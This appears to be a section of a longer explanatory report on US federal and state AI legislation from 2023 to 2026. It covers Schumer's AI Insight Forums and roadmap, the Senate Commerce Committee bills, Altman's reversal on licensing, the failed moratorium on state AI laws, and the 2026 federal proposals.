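Hawley's complaint was largely about Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who, as majority leader, decided which bills reached the Senate floor. Since June 2023, Schumer had led his own AI effort with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer wanted to educate the whole Senate first and then let its committees write the bills, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had started with a design for a regulator and hoped to persuade their colleagues afterwards. Schumer's approach got further, with several committees approving AI bills, but those bills required much less of AI companies than Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, and most of them still failed.

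### Schumer's plan

Schumer presented the plan on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The prepared text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, lists four aims alongside innovation, which he called the "north star." Security meant protecting the country and its workers. Accountability covered biased hiring, the exploitation of children and payment for artists whose work companies used. Foundations meant democracy, especially elections. Explainability meant that people should be able to find out why an AI system gave them an unexpected answer.

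He did not mention a license or a new agency. The closest he came to proposing a rule for developers was asking Congress to make companies explain their systems' answers in simple terms without revealing their algorithms. He admitted that even experts didn't always know why a model produced a particular answer, so no company could have fully complied at the time.

The more unusual part of the speech was about procedure. At an ordinary hearing, senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each, often on unrelated subjects. Schumer thought this format would never produce good AI policy, and that the technology would have changed by the time Congress acted. He proposed "AI Insight Forums" at which people with opposing views would argue in front of senators, "doing years of work in a matter of months." Committees would still hold hearings and write the legislation. He hoped for a comprehensive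 law but warned that success was not guaranteed.

### Nine closed meetings

The first forum took place on 13 September 2023, the day after Brad Smith of Microsoft testified to the Judiciary subcommittee in favor of licensing. Smith attended, along with Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the heads of Google, Nvidia and IBM, and labor and civil rights leaders. All 100 senators could attend, and Schumer said afterwards that more than 60 did. The forum was closed to the public and the press.

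Each guest had three minutes to speak on any subject, according to an unnamed attendee cited in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Musk and Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, and Zuckerberg talked about open and closed models. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, opposed licensing, as Montgomery had in her op-ed. Some kind of independent assessment seemed to have broad support.

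Schumer then asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, he took this as a message that Congress had to try to act. But his question was so general that Smith, who wanted licenses, and Krishna, who wanted rules on particular uses, could both agree. The Hill reported that there was no clear consensus on how to regulate AI or which agency should do it.

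Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Warren went, but complained to reporters that senators had to sit and "ask no questions," as Michigan Public (2023) reported. According to NBC Bay Area, Schumer said that closing the doors allowed a more open discussion. He may well have been right, since executives are usually more careful on television. But people outside the room could not hold executives to their answers in the forum, as anyone could hold IBM to what Montgomery had conceded to Graham in May.

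Eight more forums followed between 24 October and 6 December. They covered

- innovation
- the workforce
- high-impact uses of AI, such as lending, housing and health care
- elections
- privacy and liability
- transparency and copyright
- long-term risks
- national security

The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts in all. They also published written statements by most participants in these later sessions, so those participants' prepared positions are public even though the discussions are not.

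The group's attendance lists give some support to the complaint that companies dominated the process, at least at the start. The first forum's list had 31 people, including some guests' deputies, and 16 of them worked for technology companies or, in Gates's case, used to run one. Later sessions were more mixed. The workforce forum, for example, had five union officials and four company representatives, and most of the others were economists and policy researchers.

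Several people from the dispute over the pause letter attended the forum on long-term risks. Bengio and Russell were there, as were Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause, and Malo Bourgon, who ran the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to the senators' summary, participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophe, but most agreed that more research was needed. Experts had disagreed publicly about the same question since March, and the forum probably didn't settle it for the senators.

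### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence," a 31-page document they described as a policy roadmap.

The senators' most definite recommendation was that Congress spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense. They wanted to reach that level as soon as possible, using emergency funding to close the gap. Schumer said that a similar amount might go to defense. The figure came from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, according to the American Institute of Physics. Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, attended the first and last forums. Someone had already mentioned $32 billion at the first forum, and the senators wrote that everyone at the second agreed that spending should at least match the commission's recommendations.

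The senators also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and funding for testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They thought existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, and asked committees to find and fill any gaps.

They were much less definite about new restrictions on AI companies. They asked committees to consider or investigate

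- whether the law needed new standards to hold developers, deployers and users liable for harm
- what companies should have to tell the public about their systems
- when the government should require tests before a model's release
- whether to ban social scoring and perhaps other uses
- when a model would be powerful enough to need export controls, or to be classified in the way that the government classifies nuclear weapons data

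For the most capable models, the senators preferred rules based on what a model could do. Where tests could not yet measure this well enough, committees could look for a proxy. Altman had given Ossoff almost the same answer a year earlier. The senators did not specify the capabilities, set a numerical threshold, or propose a license or a new regulator. In the meantime, they encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and withhold any that failed to meet "industry standards," which left the companies with a large part in deciding what counted as safe.

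Schumer's group also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and work out a policy to match. The introduction to the group's road map refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and the summary of the eighth forum discusses existential risk, so Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) was slightly unfair to report that the road map didn't mention extinction risks. But the senators proposed no specific rule to prevent such outcomes.

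### Was it a stalling tactic?

Industry liked the result. Krishna commended it, and the head of BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, welcomed its focus on innovation. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected responses from civil society groups and academics in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and described reactions outside industry as "almost uniformly negative."

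Many of them objected to the roadmap's balance between spending and protection. Damon Hewitt, who ran a civil rights group and had attended the elections forum, thought the roadmap was more like a treadmill. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" in it only three times, twice in the appendix. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that tenant-screening software already mixed up people with similar names, and that these errors hurt Black and Latino renters most. The senators had written only that "some have concerns" about unequal effects.

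Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a private process dominated by industry. Five days after the roadmap came out, the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" in reply. They warned that a legislative process with "industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public (Axios, 2024).

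Schumer replied that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the work of committees. He expected committees to use the roadmap to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year, according to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024). He had also given up on a single comprehensive law. About a week before the release, he told an audience that the Senate wouldn't wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had spoken at the first forum, was disappointed that the senators hadn't dealt with more specific harms, but she had not expected a bill. She called the roadmap "a guidance document" and said most of its intended readers were facing reelection.

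The critics have a reasonable case on timing. Almost 11 of that Congress's 24 months passed between Schumer's speech and the roadmap. A committee chair who waited for the roadmap had about six weeks of work left before the August recess, and then an election. But no rule required chairs to wait, and the Judiciary subcommittee did not. A faster process also probably would not have produced the strong law that AI Now wanted. Blumenthal and Hawley had a detailed outline in September 2023 but never reached a markup.

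Some analysts thought the main danger was asking for too much. In the fall of 2023 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called large new bureaucracies a "non-starter" and advised Congress to divide AI into smaller problems. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) quotes Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who warned that if lawmakers overreached they might "come up with goose eggs." By the summer of 2024 the Senate was more or less following R Street's advice.

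### Four modest bills

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which had most of the bills. Four bills dealt with measuring and studying AI.

**The Future of AI Innovation Act**, by Cantwell and Young, would have established the U.S. AI Safety Institute in law. The Biden administration had already created the institute inside NIST to study and test advanced models. The institute would have written voluntary standards, and NIST would have worked with national laboratories on facilities for testing models. The bill also included prize competitions for solving hard technical problems.

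**The VET AI Act**, by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for independent AI auditors. A company could then have hired an auditor to check its claims about safety or privacy, and customers would have known what the check involved.

**The TEST AI Act**, introduced by Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to set up facilities where the government could test AI systems for reliability and security.

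**The CREATE AI Act**, introduced by Heinrich and others, would have established the National AI Research Resource to provide cheap computing power and data to researchers who couldn't afford what the large companies had.

None of the four bills would have imposed requirements on AI companies, such as registering, obtaining a license, hiring an auditor or passing a test. They demanded much less than Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, which helps explain why OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, as Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported.

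The bills would still have supported roughly the testing research Amodei had asked for in July 2023. The first bill would also have given the AI Safety Institute some protection from a change of president. Turner Lee and Malamud (2024), in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, had warned in January that the next administration could reverse Biden's AI policies if Congress didn't write them into law.

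A fifth bill, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, went a little further. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, wrote it with Klobuchar. It combined research at NIST with transparency rules and company self-certification for the highest-impact systems, and the R Street Institute expected some limited government enforcement. Thune said he wanted "basic rules of the road" and limited government intervention (his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill*).

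### Cruz's objections and the markup

The committee removed some of these bills from a May 2024 markup and then postponed the session several more times. Axios (2024) attributed the delays to policy disputes and scheduling. The committee held the markup on 31 July. By the day before, Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the committee's time.

One amendment, from Senator Ted Cruz, would have replaced the whole Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's October 2023 executive order, the White House's earlier "AI Bill of Rights," and anything similar. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendment would have restricted federal agencies, unlike the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress debated the following year. No other senator supported it.

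Cruz saw the AI Safety Institute as part of a Democratic plan to regulate AI. At the markup he said that Cantwell and Young's bill takes the powers Biden had given NIST and "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute," according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed as risks misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases." A senior Republican aide told Axios that people had moved from technology companies into government jobs, and called this evidence of regulatory capture. Marcus and Blumenthal had worried in 2023 that companies might capture a future licensing agency, and Republicans were now making the same argument about an institute that issued voluntary advice.

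Calling the institute radical seems exaggerated, since it could not force a company to do anything. Cruz had a better argument that an agency could eventually turn voluntary guidance about bias into a requirement, because other agencies and courts often rely on NIST's standards. Senators who feared this could have amended the bill to prevent it, but plenty of Republicans did not share the fear. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* shows that Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, both conservatives, sponsored the bill alongside Young.

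The committee approved all the bills in the end. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the CREATE AI Act passed 19 to 7 and that the other three bills and Thune's passed by voice vote.

Accounts of Cruz's amendments conflict. MeriTalk described them as unsuccessful, while Transformer reported that several passed. One of those would have required the president to stop federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that, for example, told developers to design AI "in an equitable way." IT Brew (2024) also described a Cruz amendment that critics thought would undo protections in Biden's order. Most likely, his ten-year moratorium failed and some of his narrower amendments passed. If so, the Future of AI Innovation Act left the committee with an institute that Cruz opposed and a ban that many Democrats would have disliked, and its sponsors still had to find a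 version the whole Senate would accept.

Schumer told the Senate the next day that it was making important progress. But the August recess was about to begin, and the law firm Mintz, in its summary *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), judged that the bills were unlikely to pass on their own before the Congress ended. The firm guessed that Schumer meant to attach them to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2024), suggested the annual defense bill.

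### December 2024

After the Republicans' victories in the November elections, supporters of the AI bills tried and failed to get them into must-pass legislation before the old Congress ended in early January. Axios reported that a few Republican senators, including Cruz, had refused to agree.

On 10 December, Schumer told the Senate that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had agreed that committees should keep working toward AI legislation by the end of the year (Congressional Record, 2024). By his account, members of both parties had made significant compromises, and he had been "feeling quite good" until the election, after which Senate Republicans "chose to walk away." He thanked Young and Rounds for their work and said that a handful of Republicans should not be able to stop the Senate.

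Cruz argued that the bills extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation, which he had opposed all along. Johnson's public comments were also less enthusiastic than Schumer's description of their talks. *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, quotes the Speaker as saying "We want to resist overregulating" because AI innovation was so important.

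Young, a Republican, told Axios that nobody had ever offered him "a substantive objection" to the Future of AI Innovation Act, an account that fits neither party's version very well. He planned to reintroduce the bill and was happy to rename it. Cruz had objected in July to specific parts of the institute's work, so Young probably meant that he didn't find those objections persuasive.

"Walked away" describes the result accurately, but it suggests that Republicans changed their minds, and Cruz had not. The election improved his bargaining position because he would soon chair the committee responsible for the bills. He had little reason to accept in December what he could rewrite or ignore in January. Schumer's account is also incomplete about his own side. He controlled the Senate floor from the end of July until the election and did not get the Commerce Committee's main AI bills passed,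 although finding floor time would have been difficult even with broad support.

The bills expired with the Congress on 3 January 2025. Hickenlooper's and Luján's offices said that they would reintroduce theirs.

### The House task force

The House started later than the Senate. In February 2024 Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, a week after Schumer's speech, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

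The task force wanted Congress to proceed in small steps, relying mainly on the agencies that already regulated each industry and giving them more expertise in AI. Montgomery had asked for much the same in 2023. The task force's members thought Congress should first ask whether AI had created a new problem or only a new version of an old one that existing law could handle. Obernolte had urged similar caution in March 2023.

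Axios reported before publication that the task force had included a section on civil rights but endorsed no bills in it. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, said the CREATE AI Act came up throughout the report. By the end of 2024, leading members of both parties in both chambers had studied AI for a year or more, and neither chamber's group had recommended the licensing that Altman, Graham, Blumenthal and Hawley had favored in some form in 2023.

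### Election deepfakes

The roadmap described elections as urgent because Americans would vote in November. On the day of its release, the Senate Rules Committee, chaired by Klobuchar, sent three bills to the full Senate.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned using AI to make materially deceptive content about federal candidates to influence an election. Its sponsors included Klobuchar, Coons, Hawley, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required disclaimers on certain political ads made with AI, and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have provided guidance for election officials.

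None of the three bills became law, so the 2024 election took place without them. The first was the hardest to write because a ban on deceptive political content has to allow satire and ordinary exaggeration, which the First Amendment protects. The third bill also failed, though it didn't raise this problem.

### The narrow measures that passed

Congress had more success with sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, by Cruz and Klobuchar, was among the bills the Commerce Committee approved on 31 July 2024. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 the Senate passed it again, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

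The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful images rather than risk missing the deadline.

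This restricted technology companies, and its main Republican sponsor was the senator who had blocked Hawley's liability bill and fought the AI Safety Institute. But it created no duties for developers of software that produced fake images, unless they also ran platforms where people shared them. It dealt with a specific act and an identifiable victim, so Congress did not have to decide how dangerous AI was or which models counted as advanced.

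A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would have given victims of sexual deepfakes a federal right to sue, as Hawley wanted. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in 2024. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told Axios in December that Republican leaders in the House were committed to advancing it, but the House did not pass it before the Congress ended.

The annual defense bills carried a few other measures. The fiscal 2024 act set up a program to reward people who found flaws in AI models the Pentagon was using, and a prize competition for tools to detect and watermark AI-generated content. In the following year's act, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that a human must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

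## The 2025 reversal: Altman's second testimony and the attempt to bar state AI laws

Ted Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025, and on 8 May he held a hearing at which Altman testified to Congress for the first time in two years. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, now said it would be "disastrous" for the United States to make AI companies seek government approval in advance. Later that month, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

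### "Winning the AI Race"

The titles of the two hearings suggest how they differed. Blumenthal's 2023 hearing was titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence." Cruz's was titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation," and he wanted it to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025).

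In 2023 Altman testified beside Marcus, one of his company's critics. In 2025 all four witnesses were company executives: Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. They had been friendly in 2023 too, but at that hearing they praised Altman for wanting regulation.

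Cruz told the committee that Congress should treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s. His examples included a 1998 moratorium on certain state internet taxes, which he said was for ten years, though Congress originally set it at three and later extended it. He contrasted the American approach with Europe's, noting that the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and that Europe's was now much smaller. He blamed European regulation, though he also credited much of America's growth to shale oil and gas, which had nothing to do with internet rules. He promised a bill that would prevent "needless state overregulation" and create a "regulatory sandbox," in which companies can try out products while the government relaxes some rules.

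Cruz objected even to voluntary guidance, as he had in 2024. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Maria Cantwell, now the committee's senior Democrat, complained that its AI bills had stalled at the end of the previous Congress because Cruz wasn't ready to negotiate. She asked each witness whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

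### What Altman called disastrous

Altman gave his best-known answer to a leading question from Cruz, who asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said AI companies depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and would fall behind if rules cut off any of the three. He was also nervous about the government setting standards too early, and wanted the industry to work them out first.

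Some accounts of this exchange overstated Altman's position. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*, a Tech Policy Press article, that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, not vetting by developers. Altman told Hickenlooper that outside testing was an important part of OpenAI's process, and he agreed with Klobuchar that regulation should depend on the level of risk. When Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said, "No. I think some policy is good."

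Altman had still reversed his position, because the license and safety tests he proposed in 2023 were a form of prior approval. When Cruz used the words "heavy handed," Altman could easily have said that he opposed the European version but still wanted a narrow license for the most capable models. Instead, he asked for a single "light touch" federal framework.

Altman's own forecasts make the change harder to understand. In 2023 he wanted licenses mainly for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time. In his prepared statement in 2025, he said OpenAI was confident of reaching it during Trump's time in office. By his earlier reasoning, the shorter timeline should have made licensing more urgent.

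Smith also changed his position. He had endorsed Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan in September 2023, but now he agreed with Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels." Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anybody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, though Ed Markey of Massachusetts did want companies to check their algorithms for discrimination before deploying them.

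### Explanations for the change

Altman explained to Schatz that as he had "learned more about how the world works," he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far and have very bad consequences. He didn't say what he had learned, but he gave Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, the example of OpenAI's running joke about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU" because Europe's process took so long. A wait of several months is a real drawback for users, but it doesn't show whether the review makes the product safer, and safety was Altman's reason for wanting tests in 2023.

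Altman had clearly grown more afraid of regulation, but he does not seem to have decided that AI itself was much less dangerous. His prepared statement predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude," but also that general AI would create new risks. He told John Fetterman of Pennsylvania that people should approach it with humility and some caution.

In the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, Adam Thierer attributes part of the change to the new administration, whose moves he thinks encouraged company leaders to take a different approach. He notes that Biden's officials had often written about AI in ominous terms, while Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry." The administration also turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis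 on promoting the technology. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly guessed that Altman was representing his business as well as he could and fitting in with the mood.

Thierer favors light regulation and had testified at three AI hearings himself, so he was a participant in the debate he describes. He calls the 2023 debate "far more fear-based" and contrasts the two Altman hearings to show how much Congress had changed. The hearings did differ, but they were held by different committees, under chairs who had never agreed. Cruz had opposed Hawley's liability bill in 2023 and tried to block AI regulation in 2024. If he had organized a hearing in May 2023, it might have sounded much like the one in 2025.

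Politics can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had opposed California's main AI safety bill in August 2024, before the election. The company also had more to lose by 2025. ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion plan for data centers. Altman admitted to "talking my book a little bit" when he argued that America had to win with products as well as with chips and models. But critics had also used commercial interest to explain his support for licensing in 2023, so it can't explain the reversal by itself. The likeliest additional reason is that rules had become more concrete. In 2023 Altman could describe the license he wanted, but by 2025 he was dealing with a European law and state bills that other people had written.

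### Why the states acted

Thierer reports that more than 1,000 AI bills appeared in the first four months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. States had long been ahead of Congress in regulating technology. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, while Congress still had not passed one.

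They now did the same with AI. In 2024 Tennessee protected musicians against unauthorized copies of their voices, and Colorado passed a law requiring risk assessments for AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) reports critics' argument that local officials often hear complaints about such systems first and so respond first. Cruz thought Biden's executive order had inspired the states. It may have influenced some, but Congress had also left them free to legislate.

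California's legislature went further in 2024 and passed SB 1047, which covered the most expensive models. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large, costly models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Ossoff had raised nearly the same problem with Smith a year earlier. Cruz told the 2025 hearing that the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated," though both houses of the legislature had passed it.

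In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state requires a license, so both laws require much less of developers than Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. But they are binding, and Congress had passed nothing similar.

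Companies complained more about having to follow many laws than about any one law. Altman told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation." Thierer argues that, at a minimum, states should not regulate large frontier models in ways that reach beyond their own borders, because such rules affect interstate commerce. That is a strong argument for a single set of rules for training large models. It is a much weaker argument against a state law on how local employers use AI in hiring, since the employer and the applicant are both in the state.

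### From ten years to a 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's large tax and spending bill. It included a moratorium that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions. Unlike the moratorium on training proposed in the pause letter, this one would have applied to state regulation, and the House offered no federal AI rules to replace the state laws.

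Republicans chose that bill because it was a budget reconciliation bill, which senators cannot filibuster, so the party could pass it without Democratic votes. But the Senate's rules require everything in such a bill to have a real effect on the federal budget. Senate Republicans therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, which states would risk losing if they enforced their AI laws.

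The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium because they wanted consistent rules. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Anthropic also opposed it, according to Quartz. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, threatened to vote against the final bill if it still contained the moratorium.

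Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, then tried to negotiate a compromise with Cruz. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, presumably including Tennessee's. Cantwell called the proposal "Section 230 on steroids." Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, expected endless lawsuits over which state laws burden AI. Courts might then have created a new patchwork of rules.

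Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate on 1 July, adding that the states had passed laws where Congress had not. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes her as an initial supporter who reversed course, while Andrews lists her among four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. Both accounts can be right if she only ever supported the five-year version. She accepted preemption in principle, having told the May 2023 hearing that a federal privacy law should include it, but she wanted Congress to pass protections for children and for privacy before it blocked the states from passing theirs.

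She and Cantwell sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. He blamed its failure partly on "outside interests" and pointed out that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement."

The vote makes opposition to the moratorium look broader than it was. Republicans held 53 seats. If the four original opponents had joined all 47 Democrats and independents, they would have had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the other Republicans had little reason to go on record for a proposal that was about to lose, especially one that many Republican governors disliked.

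The 99 senators agreed only to take one provision out of one bill, which left state laws as they were and created no federal ones. Some of them wanted strict federal rules, some wanted to leave the matter to the states, and some, like Cruz, still wanted to override state laws and would try again. The episode suggests that it was hard to win a majority for blocking state laws without the new federal rules that Montgomery had wanted alongside preemption in 2023.

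### The defense bill and Trump's order

Republicans tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were circulating new language. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state systems. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, urged Congress not to repeat its mistake. An estimate on the other side, cited by S&P Global (2025), put the federal government's savings from a ten-year moratorium at $600 billion. It came from a trade association for technology companies, which had an obvious interest in a high estimate.

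The defense bill was in one respect a worse choice than the tax bill, because senators can filibuster it and supporters of preemption would have needed Democratic votes. Preemption also did worse in the House, which had passed the moratorium in May. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that Republicans were looking at others. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) presented this as a defeat for a powerful coalition of technology companies, which had the support of the White House's AI chief. Hawley was delighted and called the measure "a terrible provision." StateScoop reported that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech."

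Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December, with Cruz beside him in the Oval Office, he signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states with such laws. It also called for a legislative proposal to send to Congress.

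A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The Justice Department can sue to have one struck down, for example because it interferes with interstate commerce, but the department has to win the case. The threat of losing money or fighting a lawsuit might still discourage a legislature from passing a new law. EPIC, the privacy group that helped write the "shadow report" against Schumer's roadmap, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

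### Preemption in December 2026

The White House sent Congress its framework on 20 March 2026 and asked for a law by the end of the year. It combined preemption with proposals on child safety, copyright and liability, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass, because Congress was busy with the Iran war and government funding and had little time before the midterm elections.

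On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first bipartisan attempt to override state AI laws. It would have overridden them for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the preemption as covering laws on AI development, so a state could probably have kept its rules on how landlords or employers used AI. In return, the bill would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year.

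This was much closer to what Montgomery had asked for in 2023, and it partly reflected the difference between laws on building models and laws on using them. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that even with all three branches of the federal government involved, preemption would require a deal between the parties.

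By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though it says a federal standard could follow. Trump can veto any such standard until January 2029, and he wants one that overrides state laws. Democrats will be able to block a preemption bill in Congress, so in exchange for passing one they can ask for stronger federal rules than Republicans offered in 2025.

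## The federal proposals of 2026 compared with those of 2023

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies, limiting how fast AI improves, and banning superintelligence. One senator had also revived the licensing idea that Altman suggested in 2023. None of these proposals is law, but most would require far more of developers than the bills the Senate Commerce Committee approved in 2024.

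### The Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal turned part of their 2023 framework into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would create a program in the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control. It would cover any system whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers could not release such a system without taking part in the program and giving the department the information it asked for. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

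The bill kept the framework's central idea, that a company must deal with the government before it releases a powerful general-purpose model. It also defined numerically which models it would cover, a question Ossoff had asked Altman and Smith. It relied on the Energy Department, which already runs national laboratories, rather than creating a new agency, an idea Hawley had distrusted from the start.

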